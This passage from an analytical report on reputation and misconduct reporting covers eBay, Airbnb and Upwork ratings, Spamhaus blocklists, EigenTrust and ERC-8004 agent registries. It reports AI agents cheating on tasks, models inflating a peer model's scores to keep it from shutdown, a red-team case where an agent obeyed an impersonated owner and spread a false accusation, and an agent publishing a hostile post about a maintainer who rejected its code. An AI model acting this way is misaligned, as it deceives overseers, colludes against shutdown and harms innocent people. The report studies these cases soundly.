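A second complication is that the models that reported were also the ones that behaved well. The Claude models never cheated on their own tasks, while the other five models cheated in 77 to 100% of cases after reading or receiving the same message. An agent that reports a shortcut it has just taken itself invites scrutiny of its own work, so the experiment can't show whether the Claude models reported because they were more willing to or because they had no cheating of their own to hide.

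The experiment imposed no penalty for reporting, and the teammate could not retaliate because it posted only one fixed message. Reports went to the user, who has authority over the agents, rather than to other agents that might have refused to work with the cheat. Agents posted in the chat in only nine of the 140 teams that saw a confession. In those chats, two Claude Opus agents urged the teammate to tell its own user. The agents' instructions forbade discussing their tasks, which may have discouraged others from posting.

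Still, the Claude models reported nearly every time even though they gained nothing from it. This qualifies the prediction that programs will leave reporting to others unless they benefit from doing it themselves. How a developer trains a model may matter as much as the incentives in its market, at least when the model loses nothing by reporting.

The confession also affected the listeners' own behavior. Compared with teams whose fourth member stayed silent, it raised cheating from 63% to 66%, while a message from a teammate that had left the test failing and said so lowered it to 56%. The changes were larger in models whose behavior was less settled. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated in 78% of cases with a silent teammate, 98% after the confession and 45% after the honest message. Some agents later described cheating as the team's normal practice. News of misconduct can therefore weaken a norm by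 giving the impression that everybody breaks it. The confession that Ozer and colleagues tested excused the cheating, and a warning that condemned it might have had a different effect.

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found that all the models tested, including versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude, misbehaved to protect another model, although nobody had asked them to. According to *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026), they sometimes inflated the other model's evaluation scores to keep it above the shutdown threshold. A marketplace that relies on models to rate one another would then have to guard against inflated ratings as well as false accusations.

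## Deployed systems: marketplace ratings and mail blocklists

Online marketplaces have dealt with inflated ratings and retaliation since the 1990s, and several have changed their rules in response. These changes let researchers study how reports, and the conduct they describe, change when the target of a report can no longer retaliate.

### How eBay traders answered bad ratings

eBay introduced ratings in 1996, and from 2000 only the buyer and seller in a transaction could rate each other. Each could leave a positive, neutral or negative rating with a short comment, and the site published it at once. Whoever rated second therefore knew what the other had said. Sellers had most of the opportunities to cheat, because buyers paid before the goods were shipped.

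Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, examined about 700,000 transactions in seven countries from 2006 and 2007. About 70% of buyers and 70% of sellers left a rating. If they had decided independently, both would have left one in 49% of transactions, but both did in 64%. Some of this mutual rating was an exchange of courtesies, as when a seller promised a good rating in return for one. These exchanges also helped the site by recording successful sales.

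Buyers and sellers also tended to match each other's bad ratings. When both ratings were negative, the seller had rated second in more than 85% of cases. Sellers who left a negative rating after receiving one took a median of 0.77 days to do so. Those who left a negative rating after receiving a positive one took about three days.

When buyers publicly left a negative rating, sellers also left one in 46.8% of cases. This puts the combined chance of identification and retaliation (pᵢ × pᵣ in the earlier cost formula) at about 47%, well above the 25 to 30% in Nikiforakis's laboratory experiment. Some sellers may have had their own complaints, since a failed sale can annoy both sides. But when buyers rated a seller positively in public and gave the lowest scores anonymously, only 0.4% of sellers left a negative rating. Those buyers were also unhappy with the sale, so most of the 46.8% was probably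 retaliation.

Sellers may have retaliated against complaints partly out of anger, but retaliation also benefited them. Later buyers could see it in a seller's record, which might discourage them from complaining. eBay also let two traders withdraw their ratings by mutual agreement, so a seller that left a bad rating could offer to withdraw it if the buyer did the same.

When buyer and seller rated each other, both ratings were unfavourable only about 1% of the time. Bolton and colleagues argue that the threat of retaliation mattered much more than this suggests, because unhappy buyers kept quiet or let the seller rate first. Others waited until the rating period was nearly over, when the seller had little time to respond.

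Chrysanthos Dellarocas and Charles Wood, whose work Bolton and colleagues cite, estimated that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with 21% of eBay transactions. On eBay's American site, buyers left unfavourable ratings in about 1% of transactions. Together, these figures imply that only about one disappointing transaction in 20 led to an unfavourable rating. The comparison is rough, because the figures come from different samples and a mildly dissatisfied buyer may not have had a complaint worth making.

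### Hiding the buyer, then disarming the seller

In 2007 eBay gave buyers a safer way to complain. Alongside the public rating, they could give one to five stars for the accuracy of the item's description, communication, shipping speed and shipping charges. eBay published only averages, and only once a seller had at least ten ratings, so the seller could not tell who had given which score. eBay still knew who had given each score, as in the arrangement suggested earlier for the data market.

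Many buyers used the anonymous scores to make criticisms they would not make publicly. About 15% of those who gave a seller an average of one star left a positive public rating, as did 30% of those who gave an average of two stars.

Bolton and colleagues had tested the design in a laboratory market, where sellers chose the quality of the goods after being paid. When buyers and sellers rated each other openly, they realised 47% of the possible gains from trade. Adding anonymous scores raised those gains by 27%. Hiding both ratings until both sides had rated raised them by 16%, which was not statistically significant. Both changes made retaliation difficult and a seller's score more informative. A seller with a score of 10 had about an 80% chance of delivering high quality under either change, compared with about 50% under open ratings.

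In May 2008 eBay went further and allowed sellers to leave only positive ratings for buyers. It said that buyers were afraid to leave honest ratings and that sellers retaliated eight times as often as buyers did.

Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, used the anonymous scores to measure how the new rule affected sellers' conduct. Buyers had already been able to give those scores safely for a year, so the rule gave them no obvious reason to score the same service differently. The study followed about 15,000 users from 2006 to 2009 but had anonymous scores for only about 5,200 of them.

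| Sellers | Average score before the rule | Change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| All with published scores | 4.71 | +0.06 |
| Below the median in May 2008 | 4.59 | +0.09 |
| Above the median in May 2008 | 4.81 | +0.03 |

Scores were so tightly bunched that an increase of 0.06 stars would have moved a seller from about the 40th percentile to the 60th. Most of the improvement came by October 2008. The share of positive public ratings at first dropped by about 0.7 percentage points among users who were mainly sellers, then recovered, with no drop among users who were mainly buyers. Klein and colleagues think buyers were finally reporting sales that had gone badly before the rule took effect, and that sellers then improved.

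Much of that improvement would have been cheap. In a sample of 470 negative ratings from before the change, 43% of buyers complained about communication and 38% had received nothing. Slow shipping accounted for 12%. (Some buyers gave more than one reason.)

The rule had an effect even though buyers could already complain anonymously, because the anonymous scores were averages over a year and one bad sale barely changed them. A public rating appeared in the seller's recent record with a comment and a link to the item, so later buyers could see what the seller had just done.

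The study had no comparable market without the new rule. Klein and colleagues checked for general grade inflation, changes in eBay's listings and fees, and buyers shifting their complaints from one kind of rating to the other. They found none of these a likely explanation.

Researchers disagree about how quality improved. Klein and colleagues found no increase in the rate at which sellers left, even among the poorly rated, and concluded that sellers had changed their behaviour. Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan (2018) studied the same rule and attributed 49 to 77% of the improvement to low-quality sellers leaving or losing market share, and the rest to better conduct. In the terms used earlier, the first explanation is mainly deterrence and the second mainly incapacitation.

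Differences between the samples may explain some of the disagreement. Klein and colleagues sampled users from five product categories, over-representing large sellers, and tested for exit only among those with enough sales to have a published anonymous score, so they could have missed small sellers that quit. Both studies found that buyers got better service, so the case for protecting senders does not depend on resolving the disagreement.

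The rule hurt honest sellers, who could no longer publicly warn one another about buyers who failed to pay or who threatened a bad rating to extract a refund. eBay accepted this because buyers bore most of the risk in its market. Stopping one side from reporting misconduct is harder to justify where both sides can do serious harm.

### Sealed reviews on Airbnb

On Airbnb, a site for short-term rentals, a host can misdescribe a flat and a guest can damage it. Airbnb therefore kept reviews in both directions, but neither side could read the other's review until both had written one or the time limit had passed. The limit was 14 days when the system went live across the site in July 2014.

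*Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2021) reports a randomised experiment that tested the change on trips that ended between 10 May and 12 June 2014. In the control group, reviews appeared as soon as they were submitted. The table combines these results with those from the same experiment in *Tit for Tat?* (Holtz and Fradkin, 2020). All changes are relative to reviewing without the seal.

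| Effect of sealing reviews | Guests | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote a review | +2% | +10% |
| Wrote a review with negative text | +12% | +17% |
| Reviewed within a day of the other side | +39% | +74% |

Guests also gave 31% fewer one-star ratings, even though negative text increased. Some one-star ratings had been revenge for a host's criticism, which guests could no longer see before rating the host. Negative text increased because both sides felt freer to criticise mildly, and the share of three- and four-star ratings rose after the site-wide launch.

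The absolute changes were small. Among guests who left a review, the share who wrote something negative rose from 13% to 14%, and the share who gave an overall rating of five stars fell from 74% to 73%. Hosts wrote something negative in about 3% of their reviews, and that share rose by 0.2 percentage points. Much of the 17% increase in the table therefore came from hosts writing more reviews of every kind.

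Sealing the reviews made less difference than expected if fear of retaliation had been the main reason for praise. Guests may have had other reasons to be kind to someone whose home they had stayed in. Fradkin and colleagues also found that the more candid reviews did not reduce adverse selection, the process by which poor listings crowd out good ones. Guests in the two groups later booked almost the same number of nights.

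The increase in reviewing is more encouraging, because sealing reviews could have discouraged people who reviewed only to get a review back. Instead, people wrote reviews to unlock the ones they had received. But when RentACoder, a site for hiring programmers, sealed its ratings in 2005, programmers received fewer of them. The correlation between the two sides' ratings also fell, from 0.62 to 0.21, which suggests less reciprocity. Bolton and colleagues also point out that a seller that expects a bad rating can delay its publication by not submitting one of its own, and can keep cheating others until the deadline.

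### What a bad rating does to prices and sales

Ratings deter a seller only if they affect its income. Most studies of eBay find that better-rated sellers are more likely to sell their goods and get higher prices. The effect on prices is usually modest. Giardini and colleagues cite work by Mikhail Melnik and James Alm that found a positive but "relatively small" effect. They also cite work by Andreas Diekmann and co-workers that found negative ratings lowered prices more than positive ratings raised them.

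Sellers with good ratings may also write better descriptions or take better photographs, which makes the effect of the rating itself hard to isolate. Michael Anderson and Jeremy Magruder avoided this problem by studying restaurants on Yelp, a review site that rounds displayed averages to the nearest half star, so two restaurants with almost identical averages can show different ratings. They found that an extra half star made restaurants sell out 19 percentage points more often.

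eBay's anonymous scores provide similar evidence from a change over time. Once they appeared, sellers with good scores sold a larger share of their listings than the same sellers had before, and sellers with poor scores sold a smaller share. Bolton and colleagues could report only the direction, because eBay kept the figures confidential.

Bad ratings probably count for more than good ones because they are rare. Suppose, hypothetically, that an honest seller gets a bad rating on 1% of sales and a cheat on 20%. The cheat is then 20 times as likely as the honest seller to get a bad rating on a given sale, while the honest seller is only 1.24 times as likely as the cheat to get a good one. A buyer would therefore need to see about 14 good ratings to offset one bad one.

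A public rating can reach every future buyer, but many respond by paying a little less rather than staying away. If all 40 of the data seller's future buyers saw its rating and each brought in $1 less profit, the seller would lose $40, the same as if four of them had refused to deal with it. In the earlier model of deterrence, each partner either refuses or doesn't, so counting everyone who saw the rating in *q* overstates the sanction.

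### People who never report

Marketplace rating systems depend on users choosing to leave ratings, and how often they do varies widely. On Airbnb, guests reviewed 69% of their stays and hosts reviewed 79%, which are high rates for voluntary reviews. Buyers rated about 41% of purchases on Amazon's German site and only 9% on eBay's Chinese site.

Missing reports do harm because they tend to be more negative than the reports people file. Airbnb offered a $25 coupon to half of a group of guests who had gone many days without leaving a review. According to Holtz and Fradkin, the offer raised the rate of reviewing by 70% and lowered the rate of five-star ratings by eight percentage points. In *More Reviews May Not Help* (2021), a similar offer for places that had no reviews yet raised the rate of reviewing by 53% and also lowered ratings. A missing review on these sites is therefore weak evidence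 against the target, although few readers treat it that way.

The coupons confirm that effort and indifference keep some guests from reporting, even where retaliation is not an issue. They are an expensive remedy because, at $25 each, a platform would pay for many reviews that guests would have written anyway.

Sympathy for the target also discourages reports, and a sanction can become so severe that people stop using it. On Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, ratings rose steadily from 2005, and by 2014 about 81% were between 4.75 and 5 stars. Holtz and Fradkin explain that clients felt bad about leaving a low rating because it could hurt a freelancer's chances of future work. As low ratings became rarer, even a slightly lower score began to look damning, which made clients more reluctant to leave one. Private feedback, which harmed freelancers less, did not show the same rise.

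### Mail servers that act on reports

A marketplace can stop a seller from retaliating against a bad rating with one of its own, but it cannot stop the seller from retaliating elsewhere. Operators of mail blocklists have faced this kind of outside retaliation. A blocklist is a published list of internet addresses that its operator has linked to spam, and mail servers around the world check these lists automatically.

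When a mail server receives a connection from an unfamiliar machine, it looks up that machine's address on the blocklist through the domain name system, the directory computers use to find one another. If the address is listed, the server rejects the message or files it as spam. The check takes a fraction of a second and involves no human review.

In the terms used here, the blocklist's operator is the sender of a first-hand report, the mail servers are the receivers, and the listed machine is the target. Every server that receives the report acts on it, so *q* is the share of the target's intended recipients whose servers use the list. A listing on a popular blocklist can amount to ostracism within minutes.

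Automatic action spreads mistakes just as fast. An operator may also list a range of addresses to put pressure on a hosting company that tolerates spammers, which also blocks mail from the company's innocent customers. Operators remove the addresses once the spam stops, whereas the group marks in Hales's simulation are permanent.

Spamhaus, founded in London in 1998, runs some of the most widely used blocklists. It publishes its reports under its own name, so any target knows whom to blame. In March 2013, after Spamhaus had listed addresses belonging to CyberBunker, a Dutch hosting company, attackers flooded Spamhaus's network with traffic. They sent small requests to badly configured servers and forged the return address, so that the servers sent their much larger replies to Spamhaus. Cloudflare, which Spamhaus brought in to absorb the traffic, reported a peak of about 300 gigabits per second,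 which made the attack one of the largest then known.

The attack took down Spamhaus's website, but the blocklists kept working because many servers in different places distributed them. In 2015 a British court sentenced a teenager to community service for his part in the attack, and in 2016 a Dutch court convicted a man associated with CyberBunker.

Another target, the Illinois e-mail marketing company e360 Insight, sued Spamhaus in 2006 for listing it as a spammer. Spamhaus began to defend the case but then withdrew, arguing that an American court had no authority over a British organisation. The court therefore ruled against it by default.

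| Date | Decision in e360's case against Spamhaus |
|---|---|
| September 2006 | The trial court awards e360 $11.7 million and orders Spamhaus to stop listing it |
| August 2007 | The appeals court upholds the default but throws out the award and the order |
| June 2010 | The trial court sets damages at $27,002 |
| September 2011 | The appeals court reduces them to $3, because e360 had not proved its losses |

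The courts never decided whether e360 had sent spam. They treated Spamhaus as having admitted the claim because it did not defend itself, so its liability did not depend on whether its report was accurate. The $3 in damages also leaves out five years of legal work, so an honest sender can bear heavy costs even when the final penalty is negligible.

A single mail operator that published its own accusations could hardly have withstood either the attack or the lawsuit. By relying on Spamhaus, thousands of operators benefit from signed reports without exposing themselves to retaliation from the targets. Spamhaus can spread the expense across its larger users, who pay for its data. This arrangement reduces second-order free-riding but gives one organisation a great deal of power over who can send mail.

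### EigenTrust and the choice of whom to trust

Networks without a central blocklist operator such as Spamhaus need another way to decide whose reports count. Sepandar Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina proposed one in 2003 for file-sharing networks, where some users offered corrupted files. Their algorithm, EigenTrust, gives more weight to ratings from peers (participating computers) that are themselves rated highly.

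Each peer subtracts its bad downloads from its good ones for every other peer, sets negative results to zero, and scales the rest so that they add up to 1. Call the share that peer *i* gives to peer *j* cᵢⱼ. The network then repeats the following calculation until the scores settle:

tⱼ = (1 − a) × Σᵢ cᵢⱼtᵢ + a × pⱼ

Here tⱼ is the overall trust in peer *j*, and *a* is a constant between 0 and 1. The designers choose a few pre-trusted peers, such as the network's founders. For each of these peers, pⱼ is 1 divided by the number of pre-trusted peers, and for everyone else it is 0.

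The last term keeps Sybil identities from promoting themselves without limit. If a ring of false accounts gives all its trust to its own members and receives a total of *x* from outside, its combined score is *x*(1 − *a*)/*a*. A ring that nobody outside trusts therefore scores zero, however many accounts it has. This is useful for any open system, including the blockchain registries on which AI agents now rate one another. But a ring that earns some outside trust, perhaps by supplying a few good files, can multiply that trust. If *a* is 0.1, an *x* of 0.005 gives the ring a combined score of 0.045.

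Raising *a* to 0.2 would cut the multiplier from nine to four, but it would also give the pre-trusted peers more influence over every peer's score. If one of them is dishonest, or vouches for a dishonest peer, the algorithm spreads that misplaced trust through the network.

EigenTrust also conveys good reports better than bad ones. It sets negative scores to zero, so if a peer has cheated someone 50 times, the victim's neighbours can't tell it from a stranger. The cheat loses the trust it might have earned, but no report of its misconduct circulates. New peers also start with no trust, so the designers had downloaders pick a peer with no trust about one time in ten to give honest newcomers a chance to build a record.

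The method therefore needs no central authority for the calculation, but it still needs one to choose the pre-trusted peers. Mail operators face a similar choice when they pick a blocklist, but each can choose for itself and switch if the list proves unreliable.

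## Deployed AI agents: feedback registries and a defamation test

ERC-8004, a standard for public registries of AI agents, lets whoever reads the ratings decide whom to trust, whereas EigenTrust's designers chose a few trusted peers in advance. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed the standard in *ERC-8004* so that agents from different organisations could find and assess one another without sharing a platform. The registries went live on 29 January 2026 on the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. The standard is still a draft and a second version is in development, according to *ERC 8004 Trustless Agent Standard*, a guide from Taiko, a network that adopted the standard.

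### What the registries record

The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing its services. Ratings stay attached to that number even if the owner sells the entry, so a cheat could buy a good reputation. The reputation registry holds ratings from clients. A validation registry is meant to hold independent checks, for example by a party that repeats the agent's work. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) found no validation registry operating on the three blockchains they studied, so buyers there could rely only on the ratings.

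If the data seller has an entry in the registry, the cheated buyer can report it by sending a signed message from its blockchain account. The message gives a number and up to two labels, such as "successRate", which the registry stores. The buyer can also link to a file with more detail, including proof of payment. Any account may rate an agent, except those of the agent's owner and appointed operators. Only the account that sent a rating can revoke it. A revoked rating stays visible, but the registry leaves it out of averages. Anyone, including the seller, can attach a public reply to a rating.

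The seller therefore can't delete a complaint, but it can still press the buyer to revoke it, much as eBay sellers once used a bad rating to bargain for the withdrawal of another.

An earlier version of the specification, published by Ethereum, required the rated agent to authorise each reviewer when it accepted a job. That would have stopped people from rating an agent they had never dealt with, but a seller that planned to cheat could have withheld its permission. Sybil attacks would also have remained possible, as the drafters conceded, because the owner of a fake agent could authorise its own false customers.

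The deployed version has no such requirement. Anyone who asks the registry for an agent's average must instead list the reviewers to include, and the specification leaves outside services to determine which reviewers deserve trust. Xiong and colleagues report that no system for rating the reviewers has yet emerged.

### Who writes the ratings

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base up to 13 May 2026.

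| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
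| Rated agents left with no valid rating once those are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median fee for posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most registered agents were placeholders, but many of them had ratings. On Base, about 41% of the rated agents had no link to a file describing what they did.

A new account needs some of the blockchain's own currency to pay fees, so somebody has to fund it. To find Sybil identities, Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's first funding to its source and flagged reviewers that shared one, including across blockchains. They ignored funding from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on the ledger, because it may reflect shared infrastructure rather than a common owner.

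Exchanges, which sell currency to the public, raise the same difficulty because they may pay many unrelated customers from one ordinary account. The study describes no filter for such accounts, so two strangers who withdrew money from the same exchange could count as one party. A platform that funds its users' accounts could have the same effect.

This matters most on Ethereum, where flagged reviewers wrote an average of about three ratings and the others about 11, based on the published totals. Either a throwaway account or an occasional customer might write only three.

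An exchange can't explain the pattern on BSC, where 45 flagged reviewers wrote about 630 ratings each. Twenty of them shared a single funder, and those 20 accounts posted 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, 73% of which were exactly 70. The ratings were clearly automated but not necessarily deceptive, since a monitoring service might openly use several accounts. Either way, a buyer that averages the ratings would be misled, because it would treat one party's view as 20 independent opinions.

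The method also misses some groups. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts through a smart contract. Each account gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the 80 never made another transaction. The main figures do not count these accounts as flagged because a contract funded them. A party that funded every account from a different source would also avoid being flagged. The percentages are best read as estimates of how many reviewers share a funder, with errors in both directions.

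Among agents that still had at least one rating after the flagged ratings were removed, the flagged ratings had raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BSC. The drop on BSC could be evidence of slander, but it could also come from one automated reviewer that usually gives 70 where others give 90 or more.

Depending on the blockchain, between 98.7% and 100% of ratings had neither a payment record nor a link to a task as evidence that the reviewer had dealt with the agent. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent the kind of payment that agents there commonly accept. Some of the others may have paid in another way or used a free service, but it seems unlikely that most of them did. Some ratings hardly concern the agent. One, shown on Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026), a page from a website that displays the registry, gives an agent a score of 100 with a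 comment praising audits of ERC-8004 itself.

There is also little sign that agents hold one another to a norm. OB-David, in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, examined Ethereum's registry up to 9 June 2026 and found that agents rarely rated other agents. About 95% of agents had no reviewer of any kind. Most ratings came from ordinary accounts, though unregistered programs could be operating some of those. The data rule out a busy public network of agents rating one another on Ethereum. But commenters on the study pointed out that agents may also judge one another in private, which the ledger doesn't record, and OB-David suggested that Ethereum's higher fees made it a poor place to look.

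### What a signature is worth

Every rating in the registry carries a signature that proves which account sent it, and nobody can forge the signature or erase the rating. But an account created to send ten ratings has no reputation to lose, so its owner can lie in a signed, first-hand report and pay only the fee.

That makes it cheap to offset a true complaint with false ratings. Suppose the data seller's only rating is a 0 from the buyer it cheated. Nine false ratings of 100 would raise its average to 90, for about 2.4 cents in fees on Base. The seller gained $40 by sending too little data, so a sanction it can undo for a few cents will hardly deter it.

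Ruining a rival's average rating is just as easy, because the registry accepts almost any number as a score. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. Xiong and colleagues calculate that one rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. If the registry accepted only scores from 0 to 100, an attacker would need 171 zeros to push the same agent below 90, which would cost about 46 cents in fees at Base's prices.

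Under ERC-8004 as deployed, an honest sender is worse off than a liar. If a buyer reports from the account it paid with, the ledger supports its report, but the seller can see who complained and may cut off its data feed. If the buyer reports from a new account, the seller cannot retaliate, but the report looks like any other throwaway rating. This is close to the opposite of the marketplace proposed earlier, which would conceal honest senders from their targets and penalise liars.

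Cryptography may ease that choice. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* proposes letting an account prove that it holds a credential without revealing which account it is. A one-time code would stop the account from using the same credential twice. Like Friedman and Resnick's certified pseudonyms, this works only if the issuer can tell when one party is posing as several.

Xiong and colleagues recommend tying each rating to a payment that the registry itself verifies. At present, reviewers can claim to have paid without the registry checking. On Base, 92.6% of the ratings with a supposed proof of payment came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among ratings with no evidence.

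Verified payments would probably do more to prevent slander than self-praise. A rival that wanted to post 171 zeros would have to buy from its victim 171 times, whereas a seller could get back the money its own false customers spent. For that reason, the researchers also want to cap the influence of accounts with a common funder and require reviewers to put down deposits that they forfeit for false ratings. They suggest replacing the average with the median so that one absurd rating can't determine the result. But the median offers little protection to an agent with few ratings. Rated agents on Ethereum have two ratings on average, so three false ones would be enough to determine the median.

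*AgentValve* (2026) instead limits what a buyer can lose. Each agent sets how much it will risk on the agents it trusts, and these limits apply along chains of trust. Creating more identities behind its own entry doesn't increase the amount that honest agents have extended to a dishonest agent. EigenTrust contains a ring of false accounts in a similar way, but AgentValve's limit is in money.

The effect of this manipulation on trade is unknown. Xiong and colleagues did not study whether buyers acted on the scores or lost money by doing so, and little money was at stake. Among agents on Base whose payments the researchers could trace, the median had received $0.70 in total. The reach of a report in these registries, *q*, could therefore be close to zero, whoever wrote it. Among 159 agents rated on both BSC and Base, the two scores were unrelated, so an agent with a bad score on one blockchain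 could still have a good score on the other.

### A false accusation under a borrowed name

A liar does better with an account that others already trust than with a new one that nobody knows, and AI agents offer a new way to borrow a trusted account. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave several agents their own email accounts, long-term memory and access to Discord, a chat service. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to such tools. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave.

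During those weeks, two of the agents, Doug and Mira, imposed something like a reputational sanction without being told to. Shapira asked both to move a file, and Doug refused while Mira complied. When their owner reminded them to check their email, they posted summaries of their work in a shared channel. Doug read Mira's summary and warned that Shapira was trying the same trick on both of them. Mira answered that it would stop carrying out her file requests. The warning was first-hand and accurate, since Shapira was testing them, and it led Mira to change its behaviour.

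Shapira then tested whether somebody could exploit this readiness to pass on warnings. She posed as the owner of a third agent, Ash, and told it that a man called Haman Harasha was threatening its owner and all Jews. (Haman is a villain in the Bible.) She instructed Ash to alert all its email contacts and to ask other agents to write about the man on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

Ash sent the emails but couldn't post on Moltbook because of an unrelated suspension. Within minutes, several participants asked Shapira about the urgent message, and some complained of spam. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the man's reputation suffered, but they did not measure whether anyone believed the accusation or would have refused to deal with him. The participants who asked about the message may have doubted it.

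It isn't obvious who was responsible for this report. The emails came from Ash's account, so a recipient would naturally blame Ash or its owner. But Ash had no evidence of its own and was acting on what it took to be its owner's word. The owner had said nothing; Shapira had made the claim up, and the recipients couldn't tell this from the message.

Shapira and colleagues describe another case in which an agent disabled its owner's email at a stranger's request. They list those who might be to blame (the stranger, the agent, the owner, the developers of the software and the company behind the model) but leave the question open. For the false accusation, moral responsibility seems to lie fairly clearly with the person who invented the story and hid behind someone else's name. But a penalty would fall on someone else. If Ash's contacts stopped trusting its messages, the owner would lose the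 use of the account, while the impostor could move on to another agent.

Penalizing owners could still help by giving them a reason to check who is instructing their agents, or to require a person's approval before an agent accuses anyone. But owners can't remove the weakness entirely. Language models receive instructions and other text in the same form, and Shapira and colleagues argue that this makes it impossible to authenticate an instruction reliably from the text alone.

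The test shows that an agent can be made to spread a false accusation in this way, but not how often an attempt would succeed. Several researchers had tried and failed to impersonate an owner before one found a method that worked. In another test, an agent refused when a researcher who was not its owner asked it to post a fake system alert on Moltbook, with hidden instructions for other agents to spread false news of a data wipe. The contrast suggests that a request's apparent source mattered as well as its content, but these were single trials and differed in more than one way.

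### An agent that attacked a software maintainer

In February 2026 an agent publicly accused Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the widely used charting program matplotlib, after he turned down its work. A GitHub account, crabby-rathbun, had submitted a small performance improvement. When Shambaugh closed the submission, the account replied with a link to a blog post attacking him (Willison 2026). The post, quoted in 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, said that he had rejected the code because he had decided that AI agents were unwelcome, and accused him of "gatekeeping".

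In this case the report was the retaliation, whereas the retaliation discussed earlier was against people who had made reports. Shambaugh had refused to deal with the agent, as people must for a reputational sanction to work, and his own reputation suffered for it. Anyone who turns away an AI agent could face the same response, and a program can research a person and write 1,100 hostile words in very little time.

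The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* gives Shambaugh's own version of events and includes a statement from the agent's anonymous operator. The operator said they had set up the agent as a social experiment, rarely supervised it, and neither ordered the attack nor read it beforehand. The agent's instructions were to have strong opinions and not to "stand down", but also not to be malicious. GitHub records show that the account was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in.

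Shambaugh, the victim of the attack, estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an AI. The operator's statement is unverifiable and self-serving. The heading of the AI Incident Database's *Report 6894* (2026) describes the agent as having "allegedly" published the post, and 404 Media warns that people often exaggerate what such agents do unaided.

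If the agent did act alone, the case is relevant to how often programs will retaliate. A language model told to push back may imitate people who retaliate even when they gain nothing by it. One incident can't show how common this is, and known cases will tend to be dramatic because people rarely write about agents that accept a rejection. The controlled games described earlier are better for measuring how often models behave in a certain way, although none of them let a model attack a real person on a blog.

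The attack appears to have done Shambaugh little lasting damage. He already knew how these agents worked and spent hours that day writing a public reply. He expects other targets to be less prepared.

A second false report followed when the news site Ars Technica covered the story using quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to Shambaugh. The site withdrew the article and admitted the error, its reporter apologised, and more than 1,300 comments followed. The Shamblog presents this as reputation working properly, since readers knew whom to blame and the site had a name to protect. The agent's operator, by contrast, let it run for six more days after the attack and then came forward anonymously. The agent's GitHub account has since gone quiet, but nothing stops the operator from starting another.
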